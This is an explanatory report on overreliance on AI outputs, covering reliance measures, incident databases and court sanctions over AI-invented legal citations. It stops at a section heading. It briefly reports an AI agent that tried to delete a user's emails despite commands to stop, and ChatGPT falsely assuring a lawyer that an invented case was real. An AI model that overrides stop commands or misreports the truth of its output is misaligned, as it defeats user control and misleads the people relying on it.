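# Overreliance on AI outputs and unsafe use: the incident record and whether documentation prevents it

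## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or handing over a task that the system should not have. For example, three novice hikers relied heavily on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for their route and packing list when they set out to climb Mount Shasta in California on the last weekend of August 2026. The local sheriff's office said afterwards that, on Gemini's advice, they carried far less food and water than they needed, and that a planned eight-hour ascent became a "multi-day ordeal". One hiker fell and injured a knee, and the party strayed into a steep canyon, where rangers met them the next morning, as ABC News reported in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The sheriff's office called the reliance on AI a "critical misstep", though its account includes other missteps,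 such as reaching the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, lists the case as harm from overreliance in *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), an entry whose text is AI-generated.

Companies that build AI systems try to prevent such cases partly through written instructions, warnings and training material. Whether these work depends on what people then do, so the main terms all describe behaviour.

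Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring a correct output that would have helped. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. General caution is not enough for this, because people have to tell good answers from bad ones case by case. Unsafe use is using a system outside the conditions in which people can trust it, such as in a medical emergency or without the supervision its provider requires. A person with chest pain who consults a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance is using it unsafely even if the answer is correct.

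Much overreliance stems from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. This bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a tumour because the software marked a harmless spot. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist passes over a real tumour that the software left unmarked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) applies both terms to chatbots but defines them differently. There, omission is the user's choice not to verify a response, and commission is acting on the response even where it contradicts the user's own knowledge. The older sense of omission also applies to chatbots, since a lawyer who reads only an AI summary of a contract may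 miss a clause that the summary left out.

### From misuse of automation to overreliance on AI

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. By misuse they meant overreliance, which they said leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse meant designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, which they argued promotes both misuse and disuse. On that view, overreliance is partly a product of design, which a warning to users does not change. In AI policy, "misuse" now usually means fraud, cyberattacks and other deliberate harm, so "overreliance" is the clearer term.

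*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an industrial example of each failure. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest restatement for the large language models behind today's chatbots. It defines overreliance to include both adopting a wrong output and delegating a task when delegation is undesirable. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. The paper describes overreliance as typically unintentional and distinguishes it from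 overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement and learning. A person can accept a single error without showing this pattern, and can become dependent on a system that is seldom wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, which is an action, from trust, which is an attitude towards a system. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. *Trust Us*, a conceptual paper on trust in AI, adds a step between trust and reliance, in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive and only then form an intention to rely. Time pressure and workload also affect reliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so a tired employee may paste in an answer they half distrust.

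*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people have to rely on a system they do not trust much, while others trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalogue of AI risks, combines the two concepts by defining reliance as a measure of how much a person trusts "(and potentially acts on)" a model's output. The distinction matters for any test of a warning, because a survey showing that users trust a chatbot less after reading a disclaimer does not show that they accept fewer of its errors.

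### The MIT category

Much recent work on AI risk takes its categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 5.1 is "Overreliance and unsafe use". The project's website, under the heading *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes it as "Users anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems", which leads to "emotional or material dependence" and "inappropriate relationships with or expectations of AI systems". According to the description, malicious actors can exploit users' trust to harvest personal information or manipulate them. Trust can also result in "harm from inappropriate use of AI in critical situations", such as a medical emergency, and overreliance "can compromise autonomy and weaken social ties".

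This definition covers more than accepting wrong answers. A person can become emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot without believing a single false statement, and no accuracy score would reveal the problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, accordingly describes emotional overreliance through 14 conversational behaviours, including signs of distress when something disrupts the relationship. The category is also narrower than the usual definition of overreliance in one respect, because handing key decisions over to an AI system falls under subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy". A figure for "category 5.1" therefore does not measure overreliance as most experiments define it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, nevertheless adopts the definition almost word for word.

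### Documentation and the steps through which it works

Documentation is everything that developers, providers or employers write to tell people how to use a system. Its main forms are these:

- **Instructions for use** accompany a system from its provider and state its purpose, limits, accuracy and required supervision.
- **A model card** is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and known limits.
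- **A general warning** is a fixed notice that the system can make mistakes, the same for every answer.
- **Specific information** names the kinds of task or input on which the system tends to fail.
- **Training material** teaches users about the system before or during their work with it, and may contain either general warnings or specific information.

Some documents combine several of these. *Unmitigated?* records that Microsoft, in its "Transparency Note" for the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, explains that overreliance occurs when users "accept incorrect or incomplete AI outputs" and gives the example of a doctor who does so.

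Users learn from a general warning that errors happen, which many already know. Specific information shows where they happen, so users can focus their effort on the risky answers. A developer can also change the product to make errors easier to catch, for example by highlighting uncertain passages or linking each claim to its source. These are design changes, not documentation, although companies often announce both as transparency.

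Documentation can prevent a harmful error only if the user notices it, reads it, understands it, believes it, remembers it when it matters, checks the answer, and finds the error. This sequence is adapted from the psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing model, a standard model in research on product warnings. In that model, a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must attend to it, understand it, believe it and be motivated to act on it before their behaviour changes, and failure at one stage can prevent all the later ones.

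A notice to check important information from an AI protects users only if their checks find the errors. Many product warnings don't depend on this extra step. For example, gloves protect any worker who follows the label on a bottle of solvent and puts them on.

A smaller mishap than the one on Mount Shasta illustrates the steps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, describes in *Incident 1635* (2026) a couple who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. According to the couple, ChatGPT gave 5:30 p.m. as the time of the last ropeway down, but the service had already closed when they reached the summit. A warning below the answer that it might contain mistakes would have helped only if they had seen and read it, understood that it covered timetables, and believed that it might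 apply to so exact a time. They would also have had to remember it before they started walking and then look up the operator's hours. The last step is easy in this case because a timetable gives the answer.

On Mount Shasta the last step was harder. Novices don't know how much water a party needs for an ascent that may go wrong, so they would probably have learned nothing from rereading Gemini's packing list. They needed an outside source, such as the local ranger station, which the sheriff's office recommends calling. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, guidance for product teams, lists low familiarity with the task and a lack of expertise in the field among the factors that raise the risk of overreliance. Inexperience therefore often makes people both more likely to accept a wrong answer and less able to find the error when they check.

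Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh the benefit of a correct answer against the mental effort of working it out, and are less likely to overrely when a mistake would have serious consequences. A user may therefore notice, understand and believe a warning but still reasonably decide that a particular answer is not worth checking.

Losses compound across the seven steps. Suppose, generously, that 90% of the users who reach each step complete it. About 48% (0.9 to the seventh power) would then catch the error. If only half notice the text in the first place, the share falls to about 27%, even if the text is well written.

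All of these steps fall to the user, but experts think others have more responsibility to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the 24 risks in the MIT list. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable overall, but assigned the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

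### The measures

Most experiments on reliance build on older research on how people take advice. A participant answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the right answer and can plant wrong advice, so each decision falls into a clear category. The common measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Rate of following wrong advice (overreliance rate) | wrong AI answers that users follow ÷ all wrong AI answers |
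| Rate of following right advice | right AI answers that users follow ÷ all right AI answers |
| Switch fraction | cases in which users change their first answer to the AI's ÷ cases in which their first answer differed from the AI's |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) |

The underreliance rate is one minus the rate of following right advice. Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If a participant first guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, reads an AI estimate of 20,000 and settles on 15,000, the weight is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that he or she adopted it completely. When the first guess already equals the advice, the measure has no value. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give the participant who ignores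 advice a division by zero.)

The switch fraction and the weight of advice don't account for whether the advice was correct. If a warning lowers them, it has made people less responsive to the AI, which may be an improvement or a loss. The first two rates distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, so a test of a warning needs both of those rates.

Even these rates have a weakness, which Max Schemmer and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a participant's first answer is wrong and the AI gives the same wrong answer, the final answer counts as overreliance, although the participant might have given it without any AI. Schemmer's group therefore looks only at cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice, and relative self-reliance is the share with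 a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simpler approach and ten used Schemmer's. The review's own formula for overreliance uses yet another denominator, dividing the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by all cases of initial disagreement. An overreliance rate of 30% in one experiment may therefore not be comparable to 30% in another.

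### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why one rate is not enough. An AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. For each question, users either follow the AI's answer or set it aside and work out their own, which is right half the time and may match the AI's. One group of users sees no warning, and another sees a general warning that the system can make mistakes.

| | Without warning | With warning |
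|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers that users follow, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong AI answers that users follow, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| AI answers that users set aside | 16 | 32 |
| Correct results among those set aside | 8 | 16 |
| Total correct | 80 | 76 |

The warning made users' decisions worse overall, although it cut overreliance from 60% to 40%. A study that reported only that drop would count the warning as a success. Users rejected four more wrong answers, which gained them two correct results, but they also rejected twelve more right answers, which lost them six. The warning made them more suspicious of every answer, and because most of the AI's answers were right, most of the additional answers they rejected were right.

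The result depends on how often users are right when they work alone. With these numbers, the warning has no net effect when that rate is 75%, and it helps when the rate is higher. The warning does worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the system were right on 95 questions out of 100 and the warning lowered both rates by the same number of percentage points, the loss would grow from four correct results to between six and seven. A general warning that helped somewhat with a weak model can therefore do harm with a stronger one.

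The warning lowers users' scores but can still reduce the total damage from their errors. Without it, they make 12 errors by following the AI and 8 of their own; with it, they make 8 and 16. The warned group's errors therefore do less damage overall if an error taken from the AI is more than twice as harmful as a user's own, as an invented court case in a legal brief might be compared with a missed precedent. Users who could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly would follow all 80 right answers, work out the other 20 themselves, and score 90. The warned users score 76, and the unwarned users score 80, the same as if they had accepted every answer unread.

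### Why the measures fit conversations poorly

All of these formulas assume a question with a known answer, a piece of advice and a moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary use of a chatbot often lacks all three. A user asks, rephrases and asks again, and by the tenth turn the system may have shaped which options the user is considering. The replies are long and often partly right, so a person who asks for a travel plan can accept the route, doubt the timing and ignore the packing list. Questions about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to score against.

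The switch fraction and the weight of advice also require an answer given before the person sees the advice. Participants gave one in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, but people mostly turn to a chatbot because they have no answer yet. The participants also differ from real users. In 20 of the experiments they were lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the 22 papers acknowledge this as a limitation.

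Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Researchers could measure how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft, track adoption turn by turn, or record whether users click on sources. They could also judge reliance by its outcome, counting it as overreliance if the user relied on the system and missed their goal. Judging by outcome would extend measurement to open-ended tasks, but the classification would then depend partly on luck. If the hikers on Mount Shasta had kept to the route and come down by evening, their reliance on the same meagre packing list would have counted as appropriate.

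The same researchers also looked for evidence of how often overreliance does harm outside the laboratory. They classed 147 of 1,339 reported cases in the AI Incident Database as involving overreliance.

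## What incident databases record and what their counts can show

Those 147 cases are 11% of the incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues examined. How well that figure measures overreliance's share of reported AI harm depends on which events editors include in the database and whether anyone can tell from a short summary that a person relied on a system too much. Three public collections are relevant to this question. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel that database's entries, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles automatically.

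### How the three collections gather and label cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document about a case. An editor attaches it to an existing entry or opens a new one with its own number, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors look for a specific event, a harm that would probably have happened differently or not at all without the AI, and consequences beyond ordinary inconvenience. They do not investigate the allegations. By late September 2026, the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed Incident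 1697. The number of entries may be slightly lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

Under the guide, a wrong chatbot answer "that no one relies upon" is usually not an incident, and neither is an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft. The database therefore holds wrong answers that people acted on but omits most of those they caught, so its counts can't give an overreliance rate, which requires both.

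The MIT tracker adds labels to these entries but no new cases. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to its front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Arcola AI runs the language model that sorts each incident into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, including 5.1. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version, which sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and chose a domain, a subdomain and a cause. For the second, it rated each harm's severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes.

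Nobody has yet published a systematic validation of these labels, and the tracker's front page says that such a study "has not yet been completed". Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, but Mylius gave no such figure for the subdomain labels, which matter more here. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. However, the article with the evidence is still forthcoming, and two experts may agree only moderately on whether a news story describes overreliance.

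The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor identifies incidents from news articles. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event an incident if AI led to actual harm, a hazard if it plausibly could, or unrelated. The models repeat the process on the individual articles, and if most of them get a different label, the event takes that label. A third model writes the title and summary and merges similar events. The OECD does not verify the articles. It also warns that coverage appearing more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so one long-running story may be counted more than once.

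This method produces far larger and less stable totals. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, about 17,048 two days later, and about 18,100 in early October. The OECD is still relabelling entries from before November 2024, which may explain the drop in September. It also describes the daily intake inconsistently, as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

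The monitor is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards, which need not involve any harm. On 14 September 2026, it listed as a hazard a study that warned of cognitive dependency on language models, while noting that the study reported no actual harm. A search of the monitor for overreliance can therefore return a theoretical model alongside the rescue on Mount Shasta. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out of its count because the monitor is curated automatically and defines incidents broadly.

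### How many incidents involve overreliance

The tracker's written summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, gives no figure for category 5.1. It reports only the largest domains, with malicious actors at 35% of incidents and system failures at 22%. An older set of the same kind of labels, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, allows an upper limit. The five largest domains account for 948 of its 988 labelled incidents, which leaves at most 40, or 4%, for the other two domains combined. Category 5.1 is one of the eight subdomains in those two.

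The figure is probably this low partly because of how the incidents are labelled. The totals on the page suggest that each incident received only one domain, although many cases of overreliance fit several. If a consultant passes on a false statistic from a chatbot, the case could fall under "False or misleading information", "Lack of capability or robustness" or 5.1. The model has to classify the case by either the system's error or the person's acceptance of it. The first two categories, which describe the error, contain 105 and 253 incidents.

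Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a yes-or-no question about every incident. They gave each incident's title and description to three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with identical instructions. The instructions were to count cases in which people trusted a system without adequate checks, became inattentive because of automation, or let AI decide alone where human judgement was needed. Scams, deepfakes, privacy violations and plain system errors were excluded. An incident qualified only if all three models output yes. The models had little information, since the editors aim for descriptions of about 500 characters.

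To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes. The models' precision was 0.703, meaning the researcher agreed with 70% of their positive labels. Their recall was also 0.703, meaning they found 70% of the cases the researcher considered overreliance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.528, which the paper describes as moderate.

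These results do not match the sample the paper describes, 50 incidents with a positive label and 50 without. The results table puts the models' positive rate at 37%, not 50%. Fifty positive labels also cannot produce a precision of 0.703, because 35 correct labels would give 0.70 and 36 would give 0.72. All the published figures fit the following split.

| | Researcher: overreliance | Researcher: not overreliance | Total |
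|---|---|---|---|
| Models: overreliance | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Models: not overreliance | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The equal numbers of false positives and misses might suggest that the errors cancel out and that 147 is about right. They cancel in the sample, where 37% of incidents have a positive label. In the whole database only 11% do, so the misses come from a much larger group. If the error rates in the table held throughout, the correction would run as follows:

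- Of the 147 incidents with a positive label, 26 in 37 would be real cases, which gives about 103.
- Of the 1,192 without one, 11 in 63 would be cases that the models missed, which gives about 208.
- The total would be about 311 incidents, or 23% of the database.

On these assumptions the models found only a third of the real cases, and the published count is less than half the true one.

The figure of 311 illustrates how uncertain the count is and is not a better count. Two thirds of it depends on the 11 misses in the sample. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 10% to 29%, which by itself would put the total anywhere from about 220 to 440 incidents. The researchers also drew the negative half of the sample from what the paper calls a "consensus-negative class". If that means incidents that all three models labelled negative, the check left out the disputed ones, where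 misses are most likely. A second person might also have classified the same 100 incidents differently. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends, and say that stronger claims would need several human raters and a larger sample.

Li and colleagues coded by hand 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. Two of the researchers coded each incident and settled their disagreements by discussion. They classified 23 incidents, or 5%, as "improper use", in which someone uses generative AI for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards and fails to review the output properly. The Mount Shasta hikers' case would not qualify, because planning a hike is not professional work.

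| Source of the count | What it counts | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | Domains 5 and 6 together, an upper limit for 5.1 | at most 40 of 988 | at most 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Unreviewed output in professional work, generative AI only | 23 of 499 | 5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, as published | Reliance without adequate checks or supervision | 147 of 1,339 | 11% |
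| The same, with the correction above | As above | about 311 of 1,339 | about 23% |

All four figures draw wholly or largely on the same database. They vary because their definitions, periods and labelling differ, so a quoted percentage means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

Li and colleagues also have a category for cases in which the developer did not make the system's abilities and limits clear to users, which is close to a failure of documentation. Only three of the 499 incidents fell into it. Coders worked from public reports and could apply the category only where a report described what the developer had told users, so the low count is weak evidence that poor documentation seldom leads to harm. The coders also had to make assumptions about the harm itself. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, nobody could tell whether the advice was wrong, so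 the coders assumed the worst case and recorded a serious harm.

### What arrived between May and July 2026

The newest entries illustrate the kinds of cases that reach the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that editors added in May, June and July 2026 and sorts them into ten groups. The examples below are allegations or press reports.

| Editorial group | Entries | Example |
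|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Scammers used an AI image of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee from its owners |
| Political influence | 25 | AI videos showed Kosovo voters arriving from abroad to support a candidate |
| Errors in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records | 19 | The US State Department presented an AI-generated map on which every African country label was wrong |
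| Robots, vehicles and physical safety | 18 | A delivery robot failed to detect glass and crashed into a Chicago bus shelter |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | School students in Tasmania made pornographic images of classmates |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | A fake poster announced the death of an Indian actor |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | ChatGPT discouraged a man from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism |
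| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 | Discord's moderation system banned over 8,000 users for harmless images |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | Hiring software secretly scored job applicants |

Fraud, political influence and sexual imagery together account for 64 entries, or 43%. Most of these are cases of deliberate harm, in which the victim did not use the AI system and would never have seen its instructions or warnings. Li and colleagues also found that most incidents in their sample harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Documentation for users can protect such people only indirectly, by changing what a careless user does, and it does not protect them from a user who intends the harm.

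Overreliance has no group of its own, so anyone counting it has to read across the groups and judge each case. It is most visible in the group for errors in formal records, where most of the 19 entries involve someone who passed on AI-generated text without checking it properly, often in a court filing. Other groups also contain likely cases. The public authorities group includes an arrest after a false facial recognition match. The AI agents group includes an internal system at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it. The political group includes chatbots that reportedly told people that authentic images of the war in Iran were fake or came from somewhere else.

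The size of the batch does not show a trend either. It is 36% larger than the 109 entries added in the previous three months, but Atherton warns against reading such increases as a surge in harm, because clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The batch also includes older robotaxi and chatbot cases, and some of its entries date from January 2020.

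Searches like this improve the record by recovering cases that the international press ignored. They also make the number of new entries depend on the editors' time and interests as well as on events. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 includes a series of fake medical advertisements from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, found through a similar search of news sources in south-eastern Europe. Some of the advertisements were two or three years old.

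### What the record leaves out

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of uses, which none of the three collections has. The AI Incident Database cites aviation as a model, where fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile. If reported incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, the database would show a steep rise even though incidents per use had fallen by a third. The OECD can at least compare incidents with the volume of AI news, and it notes that incidents have recently attracted more coverage but make up a smaller share of AI news. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore describes its results as patterns of media coverage.

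Near misses are also scarce. In an older set of labels at the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents are marked as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Under the current guide, a near miss qualifies only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so an event usually stays out if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A warning beneath a chatbot's answer is arguably such a safeguard. If a user reads the warning, checks the dose of a medicine and finds that the chatbot was wrong, no harm follows and no journalist hears of it. An editor who did hear of it would probably not open an entry. The database can therefore accumulate cases in which warnings failed while containing almost none in which they worked.

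Incident databases also miss most harm that no one reports publicly. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Li and colleagues add that people who use generative AI at work or university without permission have reason to hide it. Both points apply strongly to overreliance. When a judge reprimands a lawyer for an invented citation, the order is usually public, but an analyst who finds an AI error in last month's forecast can correct it without telling anyone. Lawyers may therefore be prominent in the record as much because courts are open as because of how lawyers use AI.

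For a study of documentation, the most serious gap is that the entries have no fields for whether a warning appeared, what the instructions said, or whether the user had received any training. Editors record the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved, a date and a short description. The attached articles and court papers sometimes contain the missing information, so individual cases are worth reading closely. They can show that a person saw a warning and acted on a wrong answer anyway, and at which step the protection failed.

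Even a complete field of this kind would not show whether warnings work. Suppose a chatbot displays the same warning under every answer and is involved in 100 incidents. All 100 users were shown the warning, but it might have prevented 900 other incidents or none. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the warning with similar people who did not. The databases show that people come to harm by acting on wrong AI outputs, and often how it happened, but not how common this is or whether a warning would have prevented it.

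## Fabricated citations and unchecked text in professional work

Incident databases seldom record what warnings or training a user had, but judges often do. When a lawyer cites a decision that does not exist, a judge can order the lawyer to explain which tool produced it, who read the draft and what rules the firm had, and can then publish the answers. Court filings are therefore the best-documented series of overreliance cases. The error in these filings is a hallucination, a source or statement that a language model makes up but presents in the same form as a real one. An invented decision is unusually easy to catch because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two.

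### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had about 30 years of experience but said he had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and relatives, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

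Judge Kevin Castel set out what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023):

1. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". The reply was a general discussion that cited no cases.
2. He then asked for support, with prompts such as "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.
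3. He found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He also searched for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it.
4. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar and looked up none of the cases.
5. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written.
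6. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. The reply was that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

It is unclear whether Schwartz searched for *Varghese* before the brief or only before the copies went to the court. Either way, his search correctly failed to find the case, but he thought the decision might be unpublished or difficult to get. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. A warning works through several steps, and the one that failed here was belief. A warning that ChatGPT could invent whole court decisions might have helped him, whereas a notice about possible mistakes would have been compatible with his theory that the case existed somewhere. Castel's findings do not record whether ChatGPT showed him any warning.

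Schwartz's account should be read with some caution, because a lawyer facing punishment has a reason to present carelessness as ignorance. In his first affidavit, he implied that ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* had misled him. In his second, he said he had asked ChatGPT about the case only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Even the lawyers' own counsel accidentally listed three of the invented opinions as authorities in the first version of a brief about the sanctions.

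### How many cases there are, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material in April 2025. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and a few in which AI use remained an allegation. It contained 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,455 in mid-May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

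Most of the people in the US cases are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Lawyers were involved in 4 US cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The early figures are probably too low because nobody collected cases systematically before 2025.

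Charlotin does not consider this a major problem, telling Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, supports this view. It compares about 955 US cases on the list with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But as Clio partly acknowledges, the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that someone caught. The figure shows that invented citations are rare in American litigation as a whole, but not how often lawyers who use AI fail to check its output.

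### Four lawyers in one courtroom

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed invented citations, which makes the case close to a natural comparison of safeguards. Judge Sharion Aycock questioned all four lawyers at a hearing in January 2026 and described each one's situation in the *Sanctions Order* of 8 June from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

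| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Rules and training | Check skipped | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wrote the plaintiff's brief with First Drafts, an AI drafting program | No firm policy, no course on AI | Looking up the cases | $2,500, two-year bar from the district, a course on AI |
| Williams | Wrote the city's briefs with an AI research tool | Firm policy required independent verification; most of her 2025 courses covered AI | Looking up the cases | $3,500, two-year bar from the district |
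| Ridgeway | Local counsel for the plaintiff, did not use AI | Firm policy on AI | Checking the citations in a brief she signed | $1,000, removal from the case |
| McClinton | Local counsel for the city, did not use AI | No policy | Reading briefs that carried his signature | $1,000, removal from the case |

Wilson, who worked alone, told the court that she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her. Even if she did not know about the risk in January, she knew after the hearing, but in March she filed two more documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained invented cases and statutes. She admitted there, too, that she had not verified the AI's text.

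Williams had far more documentation. Her firm had adopted its verification rule in 2025, when it acquired the research tool. She also had information about where the tool was likely to fail. At the hearing, she explained that its designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. She then said that it should cover the region, which Aycock took as an attempt to deflect. All four invented citations in her filings were to Mississippi court decisions. She did not check them, although the rule, training and the known limit on the tool's coverage all gave her reason to.

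Ridgeway's firm also had an AI policy, but it had little chance of working because she did not use AI herself and did not know that Wilson did. A policy for people who use AI tools doesn't reach a colleague who receives the text and takes it for ordinary work. Neither side's lawyers noticed the other side's invented cases. All of them learned of the problem from the judge, who had tried to look the cases up.

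### A firm with strict rules

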